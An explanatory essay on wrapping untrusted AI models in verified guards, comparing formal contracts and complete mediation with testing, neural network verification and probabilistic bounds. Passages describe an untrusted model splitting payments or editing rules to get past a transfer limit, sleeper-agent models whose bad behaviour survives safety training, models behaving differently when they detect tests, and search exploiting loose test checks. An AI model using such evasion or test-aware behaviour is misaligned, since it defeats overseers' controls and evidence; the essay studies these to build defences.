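# Verified wrappers around untrusted AI models: when a fixed contract can substitute for trusting the model

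## What does it mean to wrap a model instead of trusting it?

When people or machines act directly on an AI model's output, safety depends on how well the model behaves. A wrapper is a separate component that first checks the output against a fixed rule and lets it take effect only if it complies. Even if the model is unreliable or hostile, the harm then stays within what the rule permits, provided that the rule is good and the wrapper works. The problem is older than modern AI, since designers of flight-control systems and patient-operated morphine pumps have long had to build around a part that they could neither verify nor do without.

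Such designers want assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them very rarely. "Rarely" is given as a number, such as once in a million demands, where a demand is one occasion of use. Assurance is the work of justifying such a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome research on making models more reliable, but they do not consider it assurance because it does not produce a justified bound on failures.

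Direct deployment here means that the model takes over a job and its output takes effect without an independent check. Under this strategy, called "assurance by replacement", the model replaces whatever did the job before, and the evidence for safety has to be about the model, such as test results or facts about its training. Wrapped deployment means that the model's output takes effect only if a separate component, built and checked independently of the model, lets it through. The evidence then has to be about that component and its rule.

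These labels are descriptive, and their usage isn't settled. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes an unverified controller "wrapped" with a safety controller, which is close to the meaning here. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "direct AI replacement" for cases where a trained policy takes the place of a trusted module. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, prefer "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" for much the same contrast. They also use "wrapper" in a different sense, for the thin layer of ordinary software around a model when the model does nearly all the work, without suggesting that the layer protects anyone.

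### A fast sorter that nobody has proved correct

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Sorting correctly is critical, while sorting fast is only desirable. Suppose engineers can prove that BubbleSort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is correct, but can't prove anything about a faster program, ComplexFastSort. For a million items, BubbleSort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while a good fast method needs around 20 million. Checking that the finished list is in order takes 999,999 comparisons.

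Sha's design puts the two programs in separate virtual machines, so that faults in ComplexFastSort cannot spread. ComplexFastSort can access the list only through a small verified object called "permute", so it can rearrange items but not modify, add or delete them. When ComplexFastSort finishes, the object checks the order in one pass through the list. A timer, set from ComplexFastSort's claimed speed, runs alongside. If the result is in order and on time, the system returns it. Otherwise, BubbleSort sorts the list.

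This small machine illustrates the terms used later. The *contract* is a precise rule, fixed before deployment, for which outputs or actions the system allows in which states. Here, it requires the output to hold the same items as the input, in sorted order. The *guard* is the part of the wrapper that checks each output or action against the contract and blocks or replaces any that violate it. Here, it is the permute object with its order check. The *fallback* is the simple component that takes over when the guard blocks an output or action, in this case BubbleSort. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the guard, the fallback, the timer and the isolation between the virtual machines.

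ComplexFastSort is not in the trusted base. Sha points out that the system is provably correct for every possible sorting component, "including the use of a human to do the sorting". A language model could replace ComplexFastSort without any change to the proof. A bad sorter can still waste time, because BubbleSort must then sort the list.

*Containment Verification* (2026) draws the same line around an AI agent. Its trusted base includes the policy at the agent's boundary and the verification tools, but not the model, its prompts or its training. Mathematicians also use this approach. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) relies on a large computer search, but readers don't have to trust the search program because a separately verified checker examines a certificate that the search produces. The only trusted part specific to that work is the formal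 statement of the problem; the rest is general-purpose machinery such as the proof checker. If the formal statement is wrong, the proof will still pass the checks but will establish the wrong result.

### Why "is the list in order?" is not enough

Suppose Sha had asked only for an ordered list. The empty list contains no two neighbours in the wrong order, so it passes, whatever the input was. So does the list 1, 2, 3, returned every time. The contract has to require the same items as well, and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the full condition on a sorting function $f$, in a form that a proof assistant can check:

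$$\forall l:\ \mathrm{permutation}(f(l),\,l)\ \land\ \mathrm{IsSorted}(f(l))$$

For every list $l$, the output must be a sorted permutation of $l$. To check that it is a permutation, one has to compare how often each item occurs in the two lists. Checking only that the same items occur in both is enough if neither list has repeated items. Otherwise it can miss a lost item, as with the input 2, 2, 1 and the output 1, 2.

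Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes a fault-tolerant sort program that checks only whether the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. This takes less computation than a full comparison of the items, but it would accept 2, 2, 2 as a sorted version of 3, 1, 2. Melliar-Smith knew that the test was partial and left the designer to decide how rigorous a check should be. The sum check is defensible against ordinary programming mistakes, since a buggy sorter would rarely produce the right sum by accident. Sha's permute object doesn't need the full comparison, because the sorter never gets the means to change an item.

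A partial check is much less reliable when the untrusted component comes from a search for anything that passes it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an early case. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving changes to them, on a buggy sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. The collection presents the trial as an example of evolution finding loopholes in human-written tests. A test that checks only order has a large loophole, because an empty list passes it.

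Specifications written for language models can have the same kind of hole. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. The researchers inspected a random sample of their machine-translated specifications by hand and found a few that allowed trivial solutions, some because of bad translation and some because the human authors had left something out. They give no rate, so this shows that the problem occurs but not how often. The difference between what a contract requires and what its authors wanted is called the *specification gap*.

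Sorting is an unusually kind example in one respect. The list in the computer's memory is the very thing that the contract is about. Most contracts concern a world that the computer knows only through its records, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which brings the term over to AI agents from an older literature on software interfaces, has a formula for the extra step:

$$\rho(w,s)\ \land\ C(s)\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathit{Safe}(w)$$

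The safety argument for a wrapper is that if the recorded state $s$ stands in the right relation $\rho$ to the world $w$, and the contract $C$ holds in $s$, then the world is safe. A guard can evaluate $C(s)$, but the system's designers have to establish that the record matches the world and that the implication is true.

### Three forms of wrapper

Wrappers differ in what they act on, and Sha's sorter contains a small example of each form. Its order check accepts or rejects a finished answer. The answer has no effect until the check accepts it, so a rejection wastes little besides time. Fault-tolerance engineers call this form the recovery block. As Melliar-Smith describes it, the system runs a program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the state from before the attempt and tries an alternative program.

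The permute object blocks single actions that fall outside the contract while the sorter is still running. Wrappers like this stand between a model and something the model could change. Some alter the action instead of blocking it, for instance by reducing a speed command to the permitted maximum. Zhou and colleagues built a blocking guard for models that schedule the charging of a household battery. The model proposes several steps ahead, and a trusted verifier simulates them until one breaks a constraint. The steps before that one go ahead, and a conventional solver decides what to do next. A language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of episodes when its proposals took effect directly, and in none when wrapped. The second result is expected, because no unchecked step could reach the battery and the verifier applied the constraints exactly. The comparison of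 quality is more informative. A learned policy that replaced the solver had about seven times as much excess cost as the same policy did when it only made proposals inside the wrapper.

In the remaining form, the wrapper takes control away from the model and gives it to a fallback, as Sha's timer does when ComplexFastSort overruns. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares such a system to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the parts needed alongside the model: a monitor that watches for a coming violation, a backup controller that always has a safe response ready, and logic that decides which controller's command goes through. Timing is harder here than in sorting, because BubbleSort can start from any order in which ComplexFastSort leaves the items, but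 an instructor who brakes too late will crash. Sha therefore checks whether a moving machine would still be within its stability margin after obeying a command, since it may be impossible to determine whether the command is correct.

A learned model can take the same position as any of these guards. For example, a second language model can read the first one's output and block what it classifies as harmful. This filter has no precise, fixed rule, so what gets through depends on its weights, and we have the same kind of evidence about those weights as about the model being filtered.

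Zhou and colleagues give a short argument that a learned score cannot serve as the safety check. Suppose an action is allowed if its true score reaches a threshold $\theta$, and the learned estimate of that score may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. A forbidden action whose true score is $\theta-\delta$, with $\delta$ smaller than $\varepsilon$, can then receive an estimate above $\theta$ and pass. Raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$ would prevent this, but only if someone could prove that the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, even on inputs chosen by an adversary. In their own system, they use a learned component only to judge whether an action is too expensive, so its mistakes cost money but cannot cause a violation.

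A learned filter may still stop a great deal of harm, but for assurance purposes, a model behind one is a direct deployment of two models. The field of AI control uses weaker language models, among other techniques, to oversee what stronger ones write, and Bursuc and colleagues note that this yields no formal guarantee.

### The spectrum between dependability and trustworthiness

Critical systems contained untrusted software long before neural networks. Engineers called it commercial off-the-shelf software, or software of uncertain pedigree, because nobody had developed it to the standard of the system around it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their approach to AI is very similar to the methods developed for such components. Melliar-Smith's report describes a version for aircraft, which he credits to NASA staff. A simple, heavily validated flight program and its acceptance test stay on board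 permanently, and each improved program flies only as an alternative that has to pass the test. The manufacturer can then offer a smoother ride and better fuel economy without validating every new release to the same level. The AI case is harder in one way, because engineers can in principle study the design of conventional software and learn how it works, while training produces a network whose workings stay opaque even to its makers.

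Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the "dependability" perspective, using dependability as an umbrella term for safety, security, reliability and similar properties. It puts as little trust as possible in the AI and relies on simpler guards around it. They contrast it with the "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance for the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination. Real systems fall along a spectrum according to how far the safety argument relies on the model's own good behaviour, from not at all at the pure dependability end to fully at the pure trustworthiness end.

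Two of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples show why it matters whether the guard itself relies on machine learning. An unmanned aircraft flown by AI may count as safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft and a conventional guidance system can override the AI, so the guard contains no machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded". A self-driving car's guard can check a planned manoeuvre against well-understood physics, but it also needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from a learned vision system. Errors in that system can then make the guard fail. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own isolated track does not need sophisticated vision to be safe.

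Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report argues for both perspectives because some guards themselves depend on machine learning. It proposes layers in which simpler or differently built guards monitor the guards that use learning, with conventional engineering as the last layer. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and tell developers to stop attempting it and instead engineer systems that use AI safely. Both are experienced safety engineers, but this conclusion rests on their judgement rather than on an experiment. They also concede that correct behaviour is not easy to specify or check when a general-purpose language model does the ordinary work of a person at a computer, which is the main difficulty for their approach.

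## How much can be shown about a model deployed without a wrapper?

A wrapper needs a contract, and nobody knows how to write one for much of what people ask of a general-purpose model. *Containment Verification* proves strict rules about an agent's actions but excludes truthfulness. Evidence about the model itself isn't limited in this way, since testers can measure any quality that a competent judge can recognise in an answer. This evidence also stays useful when someone else runs the model. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that guards don't help once a model's weights are public, because an attacker can run the model without them.

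So direct deployment has a real case. Whether the evidence is good enough depends mostly on how rare failures have to be.

### How far testing goes

Bloomfield and Rushby start from a rule of thumb. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is about even. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After $n$ failure-free hours, the probability of $m$ more is then

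$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m \text{ hours}) = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

This gives 1/2 for $m=n$, and only 1/11 for $m=10n$.

Catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. That life is about $10^8$ to $10^9$ flights, so the failure rate can be at most about one per $10^9$ hours. To support this rate by testing alone, engineers would need about $10^9$ failure-free hours, which is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Self-driving cars may need similar rates. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, but Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand self-driving cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer.

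Testing is much more practical for modest targets. A common measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a component fails on one randomly chosen use. About 3,000 failure-free uses give 95% confidence that this probability is below one in 1,000, because a component that failed more often would pass them all less than 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$). But the testers have to draw the uses at random from the real pattern of use, judge every result correctly and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. A chatbot's users, for example, may start asking for different things a month after launch.

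Aircraft makers reach $10^{-9}$ because tests are only part of their evidence. They also examine how the system is designed and built. Suppose this leaves them 95% confident that it contains no faults. A system without faults never fails, so the probability of a failure-free run of any length is already at least 95%. Tests then only have to address the 5% chance that the system has faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, with such prior confidence, $n$ failure-free hours make another $10n$ likely. Without that confidence, the formula above gives a 9% probability of another $10n$ failure-free hours.

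The makers don't need to cover the whole life of the fleet at once, either. In the first year, when few aircraft are flying, they need confidence in perhaps $10^5$ hours of operation, and $10^4$ hours of testing can support that. Each year of failure-free operation then supports confidence in the next.

The 95% is very hard to justify for a learned model. Engineers of critical software have to show, among other things, that any part of the implementation that doesn't derive from a requirement can't cause unacceptable harm. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts do, could eventually provide some of that understanding, but *Containment Verification* ranks its evidence at the same level as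 red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, because a developer who replaces the model every few months can't simply count the old model's failure-free hours toward the new one.

### Proofs about neural networks

For some networks, a proof can do what testing can't. A verification tool takes a fixed network $N$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to prove

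$$\forall x\in X:\ N(x)\in Y$$

This is a *universal guarantee*, a proof that covers every output the model could give (here, for inputs in $X$), not only the tested or likely ones. *Containment Verification* claims that no method working on the model itself can provide such a guarantee. That claim is too strong for small networks and narrow properties.

In a typical problem, $X$ contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and $Y$ contains the outputs that give the photograph's correct label. The tool pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If the resulting range of outputs lies inside $Y$, the proof is complete. Often the range is too wide, because the calculation doesn't record how quantities depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts $x-x$ between −1 and 1, although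 it is always 0. Splitting the input range in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5 on each half. The leading tools use tighter linear bounds and keep splitting until they have a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

These tools compete every year. The table shows how the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the problems in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

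| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
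| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Size is not the only obstacle. The tool settled all 18 problems for VGG16 but left 75 of 200 open for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound. The comparison somewhat understates how well the tool handles transformers, because the designers of the transformer problems had removed those that a basic method could already prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition with 3,618 problems and a new format for properties that compare several networks or several runs of one. The largest network whose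 size it lists is still VGG16, and the smallest language model in the BEAVER experiments has about 30 times as many parameters.

I would put more weight on what the proofs are about.

In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a robot's vision system keeps giving the right label when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers only images close to one given image, so performance on new images must still be estimated statistically. There is also no formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian" that could serve as $X$. Proofs about the sentence classifiers in the table are similarly limited. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that classifies those numbers.

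The proofs are most useful when a network has a few inputs with clear physical meanings, because $X$ can then be a real operating region instead of the neighbourhood of one example. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and the control certificates have to hold over the whole bounded range of states. The 47 refuted collision-avoidance properties are also useful, since each comes with an input on which the network violates the property.

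Trusting a proof also means trusting the tool that produced it. One 2025 benchmark consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard search methods to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported proofs for 12, and CORA did so for 18. Because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026, second place went to a tool that its developers had written with an AI coding assistant over two months. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal. With such proofs, nobody would have to trust the verification tool, just as nobody has to trust the search program in the sorting-network result.

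### Bounds on what a language model will write

A language model normally picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore bound the probability that an answer is acceptable. Their program, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible answers and always works next on the most probable unresolved branch. When an answer is complete, a fixed test called an oracle passes or fails it. If $A$ is the total probability of the answers that have passed, and $U$ that of everything still unresolved, the true probability $P$ of an acceptable answer satisfies

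$$A\ \le\ P\ \le\ A+U$$

Suppose answers with a total probability of 0.55 have passed, answers with a total of 0.25 have failed, and the remaining 0.20 is unresolved. Then $P$ lies between 0.55 and 0.75. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if $P$ is below 0.9 and safe otherwise, so this prompt is risky even if all the unresolved answers pass.

The evaluation of BEAVER covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of failure: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Answers were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as random sampling did, with less than a quarter of the computation. Random sampling is less efficient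 because it spends computation on repeated answers.

The prompts were a random sample from a defined collection, so the results also support claims about the whole collection. With 95% confidence, each of the five models was risky on at least 42% of the email prompts and at least 27% of the insecure-code prompts. On the toxicity prompts, the figure ranged from at least 14% for the best model to between 83% and 90% for the three worst.

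These certificates mostly show that a model is dangerous, so they are useful for ruling a model out but much less useful for showing that it is safe enough. A "safe" prompt may still produce a bad answer up to one time in ten, and the bounds are often loose. For the model with the fewest risky prompts on toxicity, the average lower bound was 0.684 and the average upper bound was 0.908, so more than a fifth of the probability was unresolved even for answers of 32 tokens. Longer answers take more computation because the number of branches grows.

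The bounds also hold only for particular weights, one sampling setting, the chosen prompts and the chosen oracle, which for toxicity is itself a learned classifier. A different collection of prompts can give a very different figure for the same model. *Containment Verification* describes two related systems that deal with the choice of prompts. C³LLM puts confidence intervals on the risk of multi-turn conversations and finds failure rates that single-turn tests miss. Lumos is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, including driving scenarios for models that process images, and for running statistical certifiers on them.

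All of this is subject to the statistical limits of testing. If a model had no failures on 300 randomly drawn prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 1%, and the bound would apply only to prompts from the same distribution.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

So far, the trouble with testing has been the number of tests. If a model's behaviour depends on whether an input looks like a test, more tests don't help. Let $r$ be the share of real uses that look like tests to the model. Its failure rate in real use is then

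$$f = r\,f_{\text{test-like}} + (1-r)\,f_{\text{other}}$$

Tests that all look like tests give evidence about $f_{\text{test-like}}$ but not about $f_{\text{other}}$. If $r$ is small, a billion failure-free hours of such tests would give almost no evidence about $f$. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as training has tied the model's behaviour to some feature that tests have and real uses lack.

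*Containment Verification* cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that distinguish training from deployment and whose bad behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Researchers deliberately built in that behaviour, so the experiments show that it can persist, but not how often it arises by itself.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and this weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A proof about a network still holds within its input set, because it covers every input there. BEAVER's bound for a single prompt also remains true, but results from artificial-looking prompts may not carry over to real ones. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real requests. This is harder for a model that takes actions, because testers don't want to try dangerous actions on real systems, and the model may notice that a system is simulated.

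Testers can also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but the answer may not follow from it. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 coding prompts from two models. Among the chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to a final answer that BEAVER certified as risky. Ten prompts are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the results show that reasoning that passes the check is weak evidence that the final answer is secure.

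### Deploying a small program instead of the network

Developers can sometimes verify a small program and deploy it instead of a large network. They train the network, record what it does in many situations and fit the program to that record. The program may be a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. It tends to reach situations that the network never visited, so developers run the program, check what the network would have done in those situations and add the answers to the record.

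The proof is about the tree, so it holds even if the tree copies the network poorly, though a poor copy performs worse. This makes extraction attractive for control problems with a few meaningful inputs, where a tree may be good enough. It offers little for open-ended language tasks, where people use large models because no small program can do the job.

A related approach keeps the network and proves that it stays close to a simpler approximation. One problem set in the 2025 competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The problem set's designers approximated the network with linear formulas, each covering one region, and asked whether the network's output always stays within a stated margin of them. α,β-CROWN proved this for 59 of 60 cases and disproved it for the other. To make the problem manageable, the designers put an image generator in front of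 the network and used two numbers to represent all variation in the surroundings. The proofs therefore cover only images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those a real camera would capture.

### Where direct deployment is reasonable

Direct deployment makes sense when an occasional error does little harm, is easy to notice or is easy to undo. A poor film recommendation meets all three conditions. Testing can then provide the evidence needed, and a wrapper might be more trouble than the errors it prevents. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning from experience with new technologies where some failures are tolerable, but not where the harm would be irreversible or have serious consequences for society.

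Visibility matters because people can only fix errors they find out about. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if it keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. This is a good reason to deploy a model directly and improve it, provided that someone collects the failures and no early failure is disastrous. An AI system that gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice without anyone noticing doesn't meet the first condition.

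The other case is a task for which nobody can write a contract. Direct deployment may then be the only way to use a model, but that doesn't make its errors less harmful. Suppose a medical chatbot gives free-form advice, and 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no dangerous answers. Its operator can then claim that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations contain a dangerous answer, and must decide whether that rate is acceptable for a service that may handle a million conversations a year.

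## How can a guarantee hold whatever the model outputs?

Testing can show that a model paying a company's invoices rarely overspends. But if a guard checks every payment, the company can prove, without assuming anything about the model, that total spending never exceeds a budget. The proof is short enough to give in full, and the larger proofs about AI agents follow the same pattern.

### A payment agent with a budget

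Suppose the company sets a budget of 10,000 and draws up a list $A$ of approved payees. The model can do only one thing, which is to propose a payment of an amount $x$ to a payee $p$. The guard keeps a running total $s$ of the payments it has let through, starting from 0. It sends a payment to the bank only if

$$p\in A,\qquad x>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad s+x\le 10{,}000$$

The guard then adds $x$ to the total. If any condition fails, the fallback is to do nothing, so the bank receives no order and the total stays the same. After a payment of 6,000, for example, the guard refuses a payment of 5,000 but would still allow one of 4,000.

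Let $s_n$ be the total after $n$ proposals. The claim is that

$$\text{for every sequence }(p_1,x_1),\dots,(p_n,x_n):\quad s_n\le 10{,}000$$

The proof is by induction. Before any proposals, the total is 0, which is within the budget. Now suppose that $s_n\le 10{,}000$ and the model makes another proposal. If the guard refuses it, then $s_{n+1}=s_n$. If the guard allows it, then $s_{n+1}=s_n+x$, and the guard has checked that this sum is at most 10,000. Either way the total stays within the budget, and the same step applies to every later proposal.

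The proof holds whether the proposals come from a careful model, a random-number generator or an attacker who has read the guard's code. The guarantee is universal, like those that verification tools give for small neural networks, but it is much easier to prove because it concerns a few lines of ordinary code and no weights. As with Sha's sorter, the company can replace the model without redoing the proof.

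The guard has to check the running total, because if it compared each payment separately with 10,000, the model could send 9,000 any number of times. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario built around this attack, in which an untrusted model tries to get past a transfer limit by splitting a large sum into small ones. The paper's safety proof is the same induction, with a general set of rules in place of the budget. The model in that scenario may also try to change the rules, which for the payment agent would mean raising the budget or adding a payee. The payment agent's proof treats the budget and the list of payees as constants, so the model must have no way to edit them.

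Wu and colleagues use a constraint solver as the guard. The solver takes the current state, the proposed action and the rules, and blocks the action if they cannot all be true together. This test is sufficient only when the proposal fixes every value. If a proposal left an amount unspecified, the solver could pick a harmless one, such as 1, and find no contradiction. Their parser avoids this by turning each action's parameters into constants before the solver runs.

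### Gaps in the rule

Suppose the programmer forgets the condition $x>0$. After spending the full 10,000, the model proposes a payment of −5,000 to an approved payee. The guard computes 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000, finds this within the budget and lowers the recorded total to 5,000. The bank rejects the negative payment, but the model can now send a real payment of 5,000 and repeat both steps indefinitely.

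The induction above still goes through without $x>0$. If $s+x\le 10{,}000$, the new total is at most 10,000 whatever the sign of $x$. A proof checker would therefore accept the theorem while the company lost an unlimited amount of money. The theorem is about the guard's record, and the company cares about the money that has left its account. Call that amount $m_n$. The company needs a stronger invariant:

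$$m_n\le s_n\le 10{,}000$$

If the rule requires $x>0$ and the bank carries out each order at most once, an allowed payment adds $x$ to $s_n$ and at most $x$ to $m_n$, so the inequality holds after every step. Without $x>0$, a payment of −5,000 would lower $s_n$ and leave $m_n$ unchanged. The inequality would then fail, and attempting the proof would expose the mistake.

The record can also become wrong when two proposals arrive at the same moment. If the total is 6,000 and two copies of the guard each check a payment of 4,000 before either updates the total, both payments pass and the company has spent 14,000. The induction covers only proposals handled one at a time, so the software must check and record each proposal before it checks the next.

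Even the complete rule lets some fraud through. An approved supplier might invoice 3,000 for goods it never delivered. The guard allows the payment because the payee is on the list, the amount is positive and the remaining budget covers it. The proof is still valid, but the guard receives only $p$ and $x$, and an honest invoice could have produced the same pair.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, show that this limit applies to such guards in general. If two histories look identical to the guard, it can't enforce a rule that one of them satisfies and the other breaks. The company could give the guard delivery records and require a match, but it would then have to trust those records. The company should also list account numbers instead of names, because a fraudster could otherwise supply "new bank details" for an approved supplier.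 Whatever the fraud, the total loss through the guard is at most 10,000.

### Every route to the bank

The proof covers only payments that go through the guard. If the model can also use a browser where an employee is logged in to the bank, it can pay anyone any amount while $s$ stays at 0. The theorem about $s$ remains true but no longer protects the money. *Complete mediation*, the condition that every effect the model can have passes through the guard, rules this out. *NOMOS* (2026), which concerns guards for the tool calls of AI agents, lists complete mediation among the security principles that are older than the field.

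The classic treatment is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile and could run their own programs. Anderson and a panel of experts proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

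The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If a user can alter it, its checks are worthless. If it is switched off for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. Nobody can establish that it resists tampering and always runs if it is too large to examine.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, even while working for that user. The operating system was also too large to serve as the monitor itself. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several attempts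 to break into it had succeeded. Anderson didn't think a failed attempt would have proved much, because it leaves a system's security unknown.

In the work on AI agents, the model takes the place of the hostile user. For the payment agent, complete mediation would normally mean that only the guard holds the bank credentials and that the model's machine can reach the bank only through the guard. The proof can't establish either condition, so engineers have to ensure both separately.

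### A machine-checked proof for an agent framework

Moon and Varshney, in *Containment Verification*, apply the payment argument to an agent framework, the program that prompts a model for the next action and then carries it out. Before acting, the framework converts the model's output into a typed action, a record with a fixed form, such as "read a file" together with a path. In program verification, to "havoc" a variable means to give it any value of its type. Moon and Varshney replace the model with a havoc step that can return any typed action at any time, and they require the framework to satisfy its policy for all of them.

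A framework is more complex than the payment guard, so the proof describes it twice, with a short abstract specification and a detailed account of its steps. A function $\alpha$ translates a detailed state into an abstract one, and $\beta$ does the same for events, which are the effects that cross the framework's boundary. In a payment system, the detailed state might be a dated list of payments and the abstract state only their sum, so $\alpha$ would add up the list.

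The proof then has to establish three conditions, known as refinement conditions. In the notation used here, $v$ and $v'$ are the detailed states before and after a step, and $e$ is the event that the step produces:

$$\mathrm{Init}(v)\Rightarrow \mathrm{SpecInit}(\alpha(v))\land \mathrm{Inv}(v)$$

$$\mathrm{Next}(v,v',e)\land \mathrm{Inv}(v)\Rightarrow \mathrm{SpecNext}(\alpha(v),\alpha(v'),\beta(e))\land \mathrm{Inv}(v')$$

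$$\mathrm{SpecPolicy}(\alpha(v),\beta(e))\Rightarrow \mathrm{Policy}(v,e)$$

The top line requires every starting state of the framework to match a starting state of the specification. The middle line requires every step of the framework to match a step the specification permits. A refused action counts as a step in which nothing happens. The bottom line requires any event acceptable in the abstract to be acceptable under the detailed policy too.

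$\mathrm{Inv}$ collects the additional facts that the induction needs. The payment example had one, $m_n\le s_n$, without which the bound on the record would not have limited the money. In Moon and Varshney's proof, one such fact is that the length of the recorded history agrees with the step counter.

Under these conditions, every event that the framework produces satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of typed actions the model emits. The proof of this soundness theorem takes an arbitrary run of the framework and builds an abstract run from the same actions. It shows by induction that the abstract run obeys the policy, then translates that result back to the framework.

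The theorem applies to a deployed system only if the model has no external effect except through the verified code. Moon and Varshney call this "effect exclusivity", which is another name for complete mediation. They describe three ways a safety failure could still arise: the refinement proof might fail, an effect might bypass the modelled interface, or the policy might not capture what its authors intended. Their verification tool can detect only a failed proof.

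The method was tested on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents as graphs. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge with the matching label to the next node. The verified version accepts four types of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

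Moon and Varshney wrote the verified code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and compiled it to Python. They fed the Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test is needed because the theorem concerns a mathematical description of the framework. That description leaves out concurrency (which caused the double payment above), timing, and hardware faults.

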